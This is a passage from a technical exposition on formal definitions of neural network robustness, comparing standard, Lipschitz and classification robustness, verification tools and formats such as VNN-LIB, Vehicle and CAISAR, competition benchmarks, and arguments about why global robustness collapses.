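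All four definitions fit Dreossi's template, because the target behaviour can be any condition on x and x′. Standard robustness also fits the wider relation directly, with the scores as the target and δ as the tolerance. Lipschitz robustness doesn't fit that relation with a single tolerance, because the allowed change shrinks as x′ gets closer to x. Strong classification robustness sets a minimum score instead of limiting how much the scores can change.

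Casadio and colleagues trace each definition to a training method. Classification robustness goes with data augmentation, in which engineers add altered copies of the training images and keep the labels. The researchers who proposed strong classification robustness required the true label's score to exceed 0.52, because a score changes smoothly. Training gradually reduces a loss through small adjustments, and the highest-scoring label (the "argmax") changes in jumps, so the training algorithm can't use it to choose those adjustments.

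Casadio and colleagues connect standard robustness with adversarial training, the method of Madry and colleagues. Strong classification robustness may be a closer match. It requires the true label's score to stay above a threshold throughout the neighbourhood, but doesn't limit how far the score may rise. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that score, so the loss stays below β exactly when the score stays above e^(−β). For example, if no perturbation in the neighbourhood can raise the loss to 0.65, the score stays above about 0.52.

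### Which definitions imply which

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. Suppose a network satisfies LR(ε, L) at x, and take any x′ within ε of x. Then

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L × |x′ − x| ≤ L × ε

The first step is the definition of Lipschitz robustness, and the second holds because x′ is within ε. The network therefore satisfies SR(ε, Lε).

Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness. For example, if a network with one input and one output has an output that changes by 0.09 when the input moves by 0.001, and then stays flat, the network satisfies SR(0.1, 0.1) but satisfies Lipschitz robustness only if L is at least 90. Casadio and colleagues add that some models with standard robustness don't satisfy Lipschitz robustness for any L. That is true of functions in general, but a network made of the same simple units as ACAS Xu always has some finite L, which may be too large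 to be useful.

Lipschitz robustness at a point is also weaker than its name suggests. A function is Lipschitz continuous in a region if the bound holds between every pair of points there, whereas the local definition compares each point only with x. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the counterexample of a function that equals x when x is rational and 0 otherwise. Its value at any x differs from its value at 0 by at most |x|, so it satisfies the local definition at 0 with L = 1, yet it is discontinuous everywhere else. No real network computes that function, but a network could satisfy the local definition with L = 1 at x = 0 and still have its output drop from 0.09 to −0.09 over a tiny interval near x = 0.1.

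Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is at least 0.5 and the scores are probabilities that add up to 1. When the true label has more than half of the total, no other label can have as much. With a lower η, the implication fails. If the true label is Stop, scores of 0.40 for Stop and 0.45 for Yield meet the threshold η = 0.35, but the answer is Yield. The implication also fails if the scores don't have to add up to 1, since Stop could then score 0.6 and Yield 0.9.

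In general, neither Lipschitz nor standard robustness implies either classification definition, and neither classification definition implies them. But standard robustness does imply classification robustness if the true label leads by a large enough margin. Suppose the distance between two lists of scores is the largest difference in any one score. Under SR(ε, δ), the true label's score can fall by at most δ and a rival's can rise by at most δ. If the true label leads by more than 2δ at x, it therefore stays ahead throughout the neighbourhood, and the network satisfies classification robustness at x.

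### Where the definitions disagree

The network in the table below chooses between two labels, the first of which is correct. Each row gives the scores at x and at the x′ that matters most.

| Scores at x | Scores at x′ | Largest change | SR, δ = 0.1 | CR | SCR, η = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.52, 0.48) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.03 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.29 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
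| (0.51, 0.49) | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.40 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

In the first row, the scores barely change, but the answer does. In the second, the network becomes much less confident, but the answer stays the same. The third row is based on an example from Casadio and colleagues, in which a slight change to an ambiguous handwritten 7 makes the network far more confident. This example fails strong classification robustness because x lies in its own neighbourhood, and the score at x is only 0.51.

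If a network has a large lead at an image, standard robustness there implies classification robustness. The reverse is not true, since the second row shows a confident network that has classification robustness but not standard robustness. Casadio and colleagues say that the two definitions agree at images where the network is confident, but this holds in only one direction.

They argue that standard robustness handles ambiguous images better. If an image is nearly as much a 9 as a 7, a small change *should* be able to change the label, and a sudden jump in confidence is the suspicious behavior. They also note that classification robustness can be impossible to satisfy. For example, if a dataset contains a 7 and a 9 that are 0.15 apart, and ε is 0.1, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. A network that was robust at both would have to label that image both 7 and 9. They recommend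 avoiding both classification definitions if possible.

It seems to me more accurate to say that the choice depends on what happens to the output.

If a car's software uses only the label, the flip in the first row could make it miss a stop, while the fall in confidence in the second row has no effect. If the software brakes only when Stop scores above 0.9, the fall in confidence is the dangerous change.

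Standard and Lipschitz robustness also depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 doesn't change its answers, so its classification robustness stays the same. But it also divides every difference between scores by 100, so the network now satisfies the definitions with a δ or L 100 times smaller. In the extreme case, a network that gives every input the same scores satisfies both definitions perfectly, even though it is useless.

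Classification robustness is easy to interpret because its only parameter is ε. Casadio and colleagues concede this, but consider Lipschitz robustness the most desirable of the four definitions, though also the hardest to interpret. Few people could explain what it means for the probabilities a network assigns to two images to differ by at most twice the distance between the images.

Definitions also differ in which label they compare the network's answer with. Classification robustness, as written above, uses the *true* label, so a network that misclassifies x fails, because x is in the neighbourhood. Other definitions use the network's own answer at x, so a network that labels a stop sign Yield, and does the same for every nearby image, is robust at that image. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020), in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, take the second view and treat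 robustness as independent of accuracy. Casadio and colleagues also prefer it where possible, so that engineers can weigh accuracy and robustness separately in training. Using the true label suits a buyer who wants one number that covers both. Either definition is workable, but a percentage of "robust" images means little unless it is reported with the definition used.

### Training for one definition and checking another

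Casadio and colleagues tested how much these differences matter in practice. They used two sets of small greyscale images, one of clothing and one of German traffic signs, with ten classes each. On each set they trained a baseline network in the ordinary way and three others with an added penalty for violating strong classification, standard and Lipschitz robustness respectively. They set ε = 0.1 in L∞ distance, η = 0.52, δ = 10 and L = 10.

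Each network had one hidden layer of 30 units, reduced from 100 so that the researchers' verifier, Marabou, could handle the networks. Each network produced ten scores, limited to between −100 and 100. Marabou checked the networks at 200 test images from each set. The table gives the percentage of images at which each property held.

| Trained for | Clothing: CR | Clothing: SR | Signs: CR | Signs: SR |
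|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| SCR | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SR | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| LR | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

None of the networks satisfied Lipschitz robustness at any image. Casadio and colleagues conclude that this property is very hard to guarantee, but they also describe it as not yet feasible for tools such as Marabou, so this result may partly reflect the tool's limits.

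Low accuracy doesn't explain the low figures. The 100-unit versions of these networks correctly labelled 86.6% to 88.2% of the clothing and 91.9% to 93.3% of the signs.

The network trained for standard robustness on clothing images satisfied that property at 65.8% of images, but satisfied classification robustness at only 2%. A network's reported robustness can therefore depend heavily on whether it is measured by the definition it was trained for.

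Training for Lipschitz robustness produced more standard robustness than training for standard robustness did. Casadio and colleagues take this as evidence that people should train for the stronger property to verify the weaker one. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because by the proof above, LR with ε = 0.1 and L = 10 implies SR with δ = 1, ten times stricter than the δ = 10 they checked. Part of the benefit may come from the stricter bound and not from the form of the definition. A run with L = 100, which implies δ = 10, would have separated the two effects.

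The Lipschitz-trained clothing network satisfied standard robustness at every image, but classification robustness at only 34% of them. By the 2δ argument, any image where the true label led by more than 20 points should have passed both. For each of the other 66%, the network must have misclassified the image, the true label must have led by 20 points or less, or the verifier must have failed. This may be because the penalty pushed the network towards small scores, which would satisfy standard robustness without preventing the predicted label from changing.

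Training for strong classification robustness hardly improved classification robustness, although the first is supposed to imply the second. The implication holds only if the scores are probabilities. These networks' scores ranged from −100 to 100 because the verifier, Marabou, couldn't handle the function that normally turns scores into probabilities. On that scale, requiring the correct class to score at least 0.52 does little to ensure that it scores highest.

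The researchers also measured robustness without the verifier, using random sampling and an attack called projected gradient descent. The attack repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest and moves the result back into the neighbourhood if it has left. Random sampling gave scores of 100% for standard robustness and over 98% for strong classification robustness, so an engineer who relied on it would have thought the networks were almost perfectly robust.

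The attacks on networks with 100 hidden units broadly matched the verifier's results. Lipschitz training protected better than standard training against violations of either property, and training for strong classification robustness did not help against violations of standard robustness. Data augmentation left these small networks more vulnerable than the baseline. It helped a larger, 18-layer network, but less than the other methods did.

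These networks were tiny, and ε = 0.1 is a large radius, equal to 25.5 steps on the usual 255-step scale. Engineers have since become better at training networks for verification. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small colour photographs into ten classes. At a radius of 2/255, one network labelled 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly, and a verifier proved it robust on 66.04% of them. At 8/255, a network of the same design was right on 57.19% and provably robust on 35.49%. Proofs are now possible for a large share of images, but accuracy is considerably lower when the radius is larger.

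### Writing a definition down for a tool

A verifier needs the definition as a file in a format it can read. Most tools accept VNN-LIB, the format used in the annual VNN-COMP competition. A VNN-LIB file describes a *counterexample*, so the property holds if no input fits the description. For the linear classifier at (1, 1), with an L∞ radius of 0.15, the file is:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
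(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.85))
(assert (<= X_0 1.15))
(assert (>= X_1 0.85))
(assert (<= X_1 1.15))
(assert (<= Y_0 0))
```

X_0 and X_1 are the inputs and Y_0 is the score. The last line requires a score of 0 or less, which means the answer No. The input (0.85, 0.85) meets these conditions, so the property fails. The network is stored in a separate file in ONNX format. With ten labels, the last line would list nine alternatives, one for each label that could outscore the correct one.

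Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, find four faults in the first version of VNN-LIB:

- It can describe only one network at a time, and writers have to negate the property by hand.
- It has no shorthand for a whole image. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines, because every pixel needs its own limits.
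- It has no formally defined syntax or meaning, so nobody can prove that a tool reads it correctly. ONNX has a similar problem: its documentation describes one of the most common operations in image networks in a single sentence.
- It can't refer to a dataset, so a separate program has to generate a file for each image.

The format suits some of the four definitions better than others. Strong classification robustness needs only one condition on one score. Classification robustness needs the list of alternatives. Standard robustness works if someone first runs the network on x and copies the resulting scores into the file as constants. Lipschitz robustness is awkward to express because its limit on the outputs depends on the inputs. The proposers of a competition benchmark on aircraft taxiing ran into the same restriction, so they added a connection that copies the network's inputs to its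 outputs, which let the specification refer to both. Another team needed sines and cosines to check the physics of a power grid, so it built those into the network too. Such workarounds move part of φ into S, where a reader of the specification file won't see it.

*Vehicle* is a language that lets people write the property much as a mathematician would. Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial, builds up classification robustness for pictures of handwritten digits. With shorter variable names, the central line is roughly:

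```
forall p . bounded p and valid (x + p) => advises (x + p) y
```

The property holds if, for every perturbation p that is no larger than ε and leaves the image valid (every pixel between 0 and 1), the network still gives the perturbed image the label y. The limit on size, the validity condition and the required label correspond to Dreossi's distance, admissibility and target-behaviour constraints. The writer supplies ε and the dataset when running Vehicle, rather than fixing them in the specification. In the tutorial's example, with ε = 0.005 and two images, Vehicle turns the property into nine queries per image, one for each wrong digit, and Marabou proves them all.

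Some properties can be written in a specification language but not checked by a given verifier. Vehicle can express L2 distance, but Marabou works with linear arithmetic and can't handle the squared terms. Vehicle also allows a property to use a network several times, while Marabou allows only one use. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers than its main rival, though it can pass its results to Agda, a system for writing mathematical proofs, for use in a proof about a larger program.

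Even in a clear specification language, people can write a weaker property than they intended. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes a Vehicle property that limits the change in a drone controller's output to L/ε. This limit is a constant, so the property is a form of standard robustness, even though its parameter is named "Lipschitz". The paper acknowledges that this property is weaker than Lipschitz robustness. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, for example, it allows the output to change by up to 10, while Lipschitz robustness allows a change of at most 0.1.

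*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes CAISAR, a rival to Vehicle. CAISAR extends an established language for verifying ordinary programs and translates specifications for nine verifiers. It can express properties that involve several networks, for example that two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.125 on every valid input. Existing verifiers accept only one network, so CAISAR merges the two into one and adds the subtraction as an extra step. The benchmark proposers used the same kind of workaround, but CAISAR does it automatically and keeps the original property readable. However, CAISAR's types don't record the size of an image, so it can't catch some mismatches that Vehicle would detect before verification starts.

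Both languages also address what their developers call the embedding gap, the difference between quantities in the world and the numbers that reach the network. Suppose a program subtracts 0.5 from each pixel's brightness and divides the result by 0.25 before the network sees it. A brightness change of 0.01 then changes the network's input by 0.04. If a specification is meant to cover brightness changes of up to 0.01 but sets ε = 0.01 in the network's units, the proof covers changes of only up to 0.0025. A VNN-LIB file doesn't record the conversion, so a reader couldn't find the mistake from the file alone.

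VNN-LIB improved in 2026 with version 2.0, which has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear operations and multiple networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of that year's competition came with a 2.0 version. Tools could read most of these files and used the old format for the rest. The organisers hope to use only the new version in 2027.

### What the competition asks tools to prove

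In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), most of the image benchmarks use classification robustness, despite the advice of Casadio and colleagues. The perturbations range from a single pixel to all 150,528 numbers in a large colour image. For an object detector, which draws boxes around objects, the property is looser, requiring only that at least one box still identify the same object with enough confidence.

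In other benchmarks, the networks output quantities instead of labels, so the properties look more like standard robustness. One network estimates how much working life remains in an aircraft component. Its robustness properties allow between 2 and 16 of the sensor readings to change by 5% to 40%. The benchmark also includes monotonicity properties, which require the estimate to move in a consistent direction as certain readings change, and "if-then" properties, which require the estimate to fall in an expected range when the readings do.

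Several benchmarks concern properties other than robustness at a single input. The ten ACAS Xu properties are still in use and make up 186 instances. Others test whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, or whether a safety condition holds for every state a system can be in. A few replace pixel distance with changes in camera position, or use neighbourhoods around sentences.

Benchmark proposers often choose instances for their difficulty. For one benchmark of image classifiers, they removed images that an attack succeeded on and images that a basic method could easily verify. For another, they kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to catch tools that falsely claim to have proved robustness.

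The organisers also had to decide what counts as a counterexample. In earlier years, they allowed for rounding by accepting inputs that broke the constraints very slightly. A network could satisfy the original property but fail the version with relaxed constraints, so one tool could correctly prove the property while another found an accepted counterexample. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the network's output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to penalise a tool that claims a proof.

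## From one input to all inputs: why the obvious definition breaks down

A proof of local robustness covers the neighbourhood of one photograph. Someone who buys a sign classifier wants to know how it will behave on photographs that nobody has taken yet, so the obvious next step is to require local robustness at every allowed input. Under this definition, a classifier F is globally robust for a radius ε if, for any two allowed inputs x and x′,

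distance(x, x′) ≤ ε ⟹ F(x) = F(x′)

where the arrow means "implies". The only change from the local definition is that x now ranges over all inputs instead of staying fixed. But in many settings, the only classifier that can satisfy the new definition is one that gives every input the same label.

### One label everywhere

Suppose an input is a single number between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of one pixel. A classifier labels inputs below 0.5 Dark and all others Light, and ε is 0.1. The inputs 0.46 and 0.52 are only 0.06 apart but have different labels, so the classifier isn't globally robust. Moving the boundary to 0.3 or 0.8 doesn't help, because some inputs on opposite sides of it would still be within 0.1 of each other.

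Any classifier that uses both labels fails in the same way. Suppose it labels the input 0 Dark. Every input within 0.1 of 0 must then be Dark, including 0.1 itself. The same reasoning applies at 0.1, so 0.2 must also be Dark, and after ten steps so must 1. A smaller radius takes more steps (1,000 for ε = 0.001) but leads to the same result.

The same walk works for images, since any picture can fade gradually into any other of the same size. Image files have only 255 brightness steps, so the fade can't be perfectly smooth, but a series of changes, each within an L∞ radius of 1/255, can still turn any image into any other.

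The obvious definition breaks down because labels change in jumps. A limit on how much the *scores* may change between nearby inputs avoids this problem. If a network's score for Light equals the brightness, the score changes by at most 0.1 between inputs that are 0.1 apart, and it can still go from 0 to 1 in ten such steps. Katz and colleagues used a global definition of this kind for their collision-avoidance networks. But if the software has to act on a label, two inputs with nearly equal scores can still lead to different actions.

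Another possible fix is to define robustness only over realistic inputs. The definition might then exclude the image halfway through a fade from a 2 to a 7, a double exposure that nobody would write. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that this is not enough if the realistic inputs are path-connected, which means that any realistic input can be changed continuously into any other without passing through an unrealistic one. Suppose a behaviour, such as "labels the input 2", is trustworthy only if it is robust, meaning that whenever a model shows it at one realistic input, the model also shows it at every realistic input less than ε away. Then the model shows each trustworthy behaviour either on every realistic input or on none.

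The proof works the same way as before, but the path is less direct. If the model labels one image 2 and another something else, we can follow a path of realistic images from the first to the second. Because the path is continuous and has two endpoints, we can divide it into finitely many steps, each shorter than ε. The label has to stay the same at each step, so the last image must also be labeled 2, which contradicts the assumption. Hornischer compares this to the philosopher Timothy Williamson's argument about a person who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon, and whose feelings barely change from one millisecond to the next.

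Hornischer finds it plausible that realistic images are path-connected, but doesn't argue for it. A simple example supports the claim for traffic signs. Fog can thicken in front of a stop sign until the sign disappears, then clear in front of a yield sign on the same kind of road. A camera could record every image along the way, so there is a path of realistic images from Stop to Yield unless the specification excludes thick fog.

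### Four principles that cannot all hold

Hornischer's main theorem needs no distance, radius or path. It leaves open what "robustly" and "trustworthy" mean, and assumes only some basic logic and four principles:

- *Factivity:* if a model robustly shows a behaviour at an input, it shows the behaviour at that input.
- *Robustness:* wherever a model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
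- *Countermodels:* if a model fails to show a trustworthy behaviour at some input, there is an input at which it *robustly* fails to show it. For "labels the input 7", a clearly written 2 or a completely black image should do.
- *Moore-closure:* if a behaviour is trustworthy, then so is the model's resistance to being tricked into it. More exactly, "the model either shows this behaviour or robustly doesn't show it" is also trustworthy. The name comes from sentences such as "it is raining, but I don't know it", which can be true although nobody can know them of themselves.

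Each principle sounds reasonable, but together they make every trustworthy behaviour trivial. A behaviour is trivial if a model that shows it at any input similar to a given one shows it at all such inputs, so there is no boundary between inputs where the model shows the behaviour and inputs where it doesn't.

Suppose "labels the input as 7" is trustworthy, and "robustly" means "at all similar inputs". An input is *trickable* if the model doesn't label it as 7 but does label some similar input as 7.

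1. Suppose there is a trickable input. By Moore-closure, "the input is not trickable" describes a trustworthy behaviour.
2. That behaviour fails at the trickable input. By Countermodels, it must robustly fail at some input t, so every input similar to t is trickable.
3. A model never labels a trickable input 7, so it labels nothing similar to t as 7.
4. By Factivity, t itself is trickable, so the model labels something similar to t as 7. This contradicts step 3.

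Therefore, no input is trickable. If the model labels even one input similar to a given input as a 7, it also labels the given input as a 7, and by the Robustness principle it then labels every similar input as a 7. The argument is adapted from Fitch's paradox, a result in the theory of knowledge that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

The Countermodels principle seems to be the weakest of the four. It is natural for "labels the input 7", but the proof applies it to "the input is not trickable". There it requires an input surrounded entirely by trickable ones, which steps 3 and 4 show cannot exist. Applying the principle here therefore amounts to banning trickable inputs, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Hornischer supports the principles by noting that all four hold when "robustly" means "within a fixed radius" and every robust behaviour counts as trustworthy.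 However, they hold in that case because the fixed radius has already made every robust behaviour trivial.

With a fixed radius ε, the obvious definition can work if the classes lie far enough apart. A globally robust classifier then doesn't have to give every input the same label. Hornischer sorts inputs into clusters, where two inputs belong to the same cluster if a chain of allowed inputs links them and every step is shorter than ε. A robust classifier must give all inputs in a cluster the same label, but the label can change between clusters. Suppose a sensor on a production line only reads brightness values from 0 to 0.3, for dark parts, and from 0.7 to 1, for light parts. With ε = 0.1, no chain crosses the gap, so the classifier with its boundary at 0.5 is both globally robust and useful.

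### How far apart are real classes?

For each image in four datasets, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and larger photographs from selected categories (Restricted ImageNet). The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset next to the radius researchers usually test.

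| Dataset | Smallest gap between training images | Smallest gap from a test image to a training image | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The gaps between training images range from about 3 times the usual radius for house numbers to 36 times for Restricted ImageNet. To get these figures, Yang and colleagues had to set aside a few bad examples. In the house numbers, these were 3 of 73,257 images: two copies of one picture with conflicting labels, and one image that was mostly noise.

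They also proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust within r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An image of a stop sign is at distance 0 from the class Stop and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation smaller than r leaves it less than r from Stop and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same. Conversely, *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) shows that if a classifier is locally robust within ε at two inputs it labels differently, those inputs must be more than 2ε apart.

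These results are good evidence against the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict on these datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict comes from current training methods, not from the data. The results are a weaker defence of the global definition, because the gaps separate the images in a dataset, not all the images a system could receive. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that images close to another class are too rare to turn up in the test sets. That may be true of tidy collections of photographs, but a car may have to drive through fog even if its test set contains no foggy images.

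The choice of norm also makes the gaps look wide. Two house-number images are 0.094 apart in L∞ distance if a single pixel value differs by 24 of the 255 brightness steps, even if the rest are identical.

A robust classifier may also exist without anyone being able to train it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) accepts that accurate and robust classifiers exist for many tasks, citing human vision as evidence, but argues that this doesn't mean a learning algorithm can find one from data. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem describes a family of artificial problems in which the sign of one input number always reveals the label, so an algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate classifier from that number alone. A perfectly robust classifier also exists for each problem, but it isn't necessarily learnable just because the accurate one is easy to learn. The nearest-member classifier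 has a similar difficulty, since using it requires knowing every possible image of a stop sign.

### A radius that varies with the input

If a fixed radius is too strict, the radius could depend on the input. A behaviour is then robust at an input if the model keeps showing it at every input within *some* distance ε > 0, however small. An input with brightness 0.4 keeps the label Dark under any change smaller than 0.1, and one with brightness 0.499 keeps it under any change smaller than 0.001. Every input labelled Dark has such a radius, so the label is robust in this sense, and the model still has two labels.

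Hornischer points out that this definition has the advantage of not requiring a choice between the usual norms, L1, L2 and L∞. The choice of norm affects how large a neighbourhood is, but not whether an input has a neighbourhood in which the behaviour persists.

The drawback is that nearly every classifier passes. Suppose a network computes the probability that an image shows a stop sign and answers Yes if the probability is above 0.9. Typical networks are continuous functions, so small enough changes to the image produce small changes in the probability. If the probability is 0.93, there is some radius within which it stays above 0.9. If it is 0.9000001, there is still such a radius, though a far smaller one. Hornischer concludes that every such classifier is automatically robust when it answers Yes, however badly someone trained it. That would include a classifier that a few stickers can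 fool.

Because the threshold is strict, an image with a probability of exactly 0.9 gets the answer No. But images with a slightly higher probability may lie arbitrarily close to it, and then No is not robust there. The Countermodels principle also fails at these boundary images. They are trickable, but no image has only trickable images around it, because the boundary has no thickness.

Setting a minimum radius would rule out radii too small for a computer to represent, which are useless in practice. But a minimum radius is itself a fixed radius, so the earlier argument of stepping from one end of the interval to the other applies again. Hornischer suggests looking for a notion of closeness that matches human perception better than pixel values do, but doesn't supply one.

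### A probability threshold

Hornischer also considers requiring a behaviour on most, rather than all, similar inputs. For each input, we choose a threshold τ and a probability distribution that favours similar inputs. The behaviour is robust at that input if the system has a probability above τ of showing it on an input drawn from the distribution.

For the brightness classifier, let the distribution be uniform over all inputs within 0.1 of the original, and let τ be 0.7. At 0.45, the distribution runs from 0.35 to 0.55, and three quarters of it is below 0.5, so the label Dark is robust. At 0.48, only 60% is below 0.5, so the label isn't robust. The region where robustness fails is smaller than before, but it still exists.

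Hornischer's example shows that a behaviour can be robust everywhere it occurs without being trivial. It has two inputs, a and b, and τ = 2/3. The model labels input a as Stop and gives input b a different label. The distribution for a puts 3/4 on a and 1/4 on b, and the distribution for b puts 1/2 on each. At a, Stop has probability 3/4, which is above 2/3, so it is robust. Since a is the only input labelled Stop, the label is robust wherever it occurs. At b, Stop and "not Stop" each have probability 1/2, so neither is robust and b sits on a boundary. Countermodels fails again, because "not Stop" has a probability of only 1/4 at a and 1/2 at b, so there is no input at which the model robustly fails to answer Stop.

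This definition is stricter than the one with a varying radius, because a classifier can fail it near a boundary. Hornischer considers it the most promising of the three, but leaves open whether it is satisfactory. It has at least three costs:

- It tolerates adversarial examples. At brightness 0.45, a quarter of the neighbourhood has the wrong label, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random.
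- It gives up Factivity. If an image is labelled Yield but most of the probability around it falls on images labelled Stop, the model counts as robustly answering Stop at an image where it answers Yield.
- Its guarantees don't combine. A model might robustly recognise a sign as red, with probability 3/4, and robustly recognise it as octagonal, also with probability 3/4, yet get both right with a probability of only 1/2. Ordinary proofs do combine, since two properties that hold throughout a neighbourhood also hold there together.

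### A "don't know" output

Neither Stop nor Yield is a good answer when fog half hides a sign. Leino and colleagues let the classifier answer "don't know". Their version of global robustness requires that, for any two inputs within ε of each other, the labels agree *or* at least one answer is "don't know". Inputs that receive different labels, other than "don't know", must therefore be more than ε apart.

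The brightness classifier can satisfy this for ε = 0.1 if it answers Dark below 0.45, Light above 0.55 and "don't know" in between. An input must then move by more than 0.1 to get from Dark to Light. Hornischer's theorem still applies to the label Dark, which changes to "don't know" at 0.45. The new definition avoids the collapse because it allows this change and rules out only direct changes between rival labels.

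Leino and colleagues build the extra "don't know" output into the network. For each label, they compute a limit on how fast its score can change as the input moves. If that limit is 10 per unit of distance for both Stop and Yield, and the test radius is 0.1, each score can change by at most 1. Suppose Stop scores 5 and Yield scores 2. In the worst case, Stop falls to 4 and Yield rises to 3, so Stop is still ahead and the network outputs Stop. If Yield scores 3.5 instead, it could rise to 4.5 and overtake Stop, so the network outputs "don't know". Whenever the network outputs a label, the original network without the extra output is guaranteed to be locally robust at that input. Running the test with a radius of ε/2 gives global robustness for ε, because two inputs that pass with different labels must be more than ε apart.

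The limits come from multiplying together one number per layer of the network, and they only need to be computed once, after training. Checking a new image then takes hardly longer than running the network. Leino and colleagues checked the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, compared with 2,515.6 seconds for one of the earlier methods they tried. Their results are for L2 distance, and they found that limits computed the same way for L∞ are too loose.

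A classifier that always answers "don't know" satisfies the definition, so a useful claim must also include how often the classifier answers and how often it is right. In 2021 results on CIFAR-10, with an L2 radius of 36/255, an ordinary network labelled 85.7% of test images correctly but passed the robustness test on none of them. The network of Leino and colleagues labelled 77.0% correctly before the test was applied, and 58.4% were both correct and certified. On the other 41.6%, it abstained or gave a wrong label. On handwritten digits, with a radius of 0.3, the drop was much smaller, from 99.0% correct to 95.7% both correct and certified.

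An attacker could also try to make the classifier abstain. The definition allows a small change to turn Stop into "don't know", so stickers could still keep a car from recognising the sign. That may be acceptable if the car slows down whenever its classifier abstains, but not if it carries on as if there were no sign. The definition covers only the classifier, so it doesn't specify how the car responds.

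### A share or an average

We can also keep the local definition and report how often it holds. The brightness classifier is locally robust within 0.1 at every input except those from 0.4 up to 0.6. If inputs are spread evenly, it is robust at 80% of them. A closely related measure, which Yang and colleagues call *astuteness*, also requires the label to be correct. It is the probability that a random example gets the right label throughout its neighbourhood. The percentages that verification researchers report for test images are usually estimates of astuteness.

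A few inputs near a decision boundary only slightly lower the share of inputs at which the classifier is robust. But this share depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs that the system receives in use. If half of all inputs fall between 0.4 and 0.6, the share drops to about 50%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

The effect can be far larger for images. Suppose a classifier compares the average of 2,700 pixel values with 0.5, and its inputs are random noise, with each value equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Nearly all the averages fall within 0.02 of 0.5. An L∞ perturbation of 0.1 can shift the average by almost 0.1, so the classifier is robust at practically none of these images. With a single pixel and the same radius, it was robust at 80% of inputs. Photographs vary much more in brightness than noise does, so the share would be higher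 for them, but calculating it requires knowing which photographs the system will receive.

The share of inputs that pass the neighbourhood test also doesn't distinguish between failing inputs whose label flips at a distance of 0.09 and those whose label flips at 0.0001. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) takes these distances into account. It defines an input's maximum safe radius as the largest radius within which the label stays the same, and global robustness as the average of these radii over a finite test set. For the brightness classifier, an input's maximum safe radius is its distance from 0.5, so the average is 0.25 if the inputs are evenly spread.

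Ruan and colleagues work with L0 distance, so a radius is the number of pixels that may change. Computing the average exactly is NP-hard. To find out whether changing one pixel can alter the label of a small digit image, one must check each of its 784 pixels, and for two pixels there are 306,936 pairs to check. They therefore compute a lower and an upper limit and narrow the gap between them for as long as the user is willing to wait.

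An average can hide the inputs that matter most. If nine images each have a safe radius of 10 pixels and the tenth has a radius of 0, the average is 9 pixels, the same as if all ten had a radius of 9. A company that sorts holiday photographs might not care about the difference, but a car maker should. Reporting the lowest radius instead would bring back the original problem, because the lowest radius over all inputs is zero.

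### Does the collapse discredit local proofs?

Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), draw much more drastic conclusions from the same facts. They show that no classifier with real-valued inputs and more than one label is globally robust for any radius, so every such classifier has an input at which it isn't locally robust. They conclude that robustness can't be certified, and that any result from the VNN-COMP verification competition that finds a network robust is "necessarily incorrect".

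Their example is a classifier that takes a single number as input and is trained on five points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. Standard software places the boundary at about 0.6946. The nearest training point, 0.7, is about 0.0054 away. Someone who checks only the training points will therefore find the classifier robust for any radius below about 0.0054, even though it isn't robust at the boundary for any positive radius.

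They also used the verifier Marabou to search two copies of a network for a pair of inputs within ε of each other but with different labels. On three of the five networks, including one for German traffic signs, Marabou found such a pair at every radius from 0.1 down to 0.001, in under a minute each time. On the other two, it timed out after an hour. The successes confirm the theory, but they don't measure how often such pairs occur in use. The search allowed any combination of pixel values, so the pairs needn't look like traffic signs.

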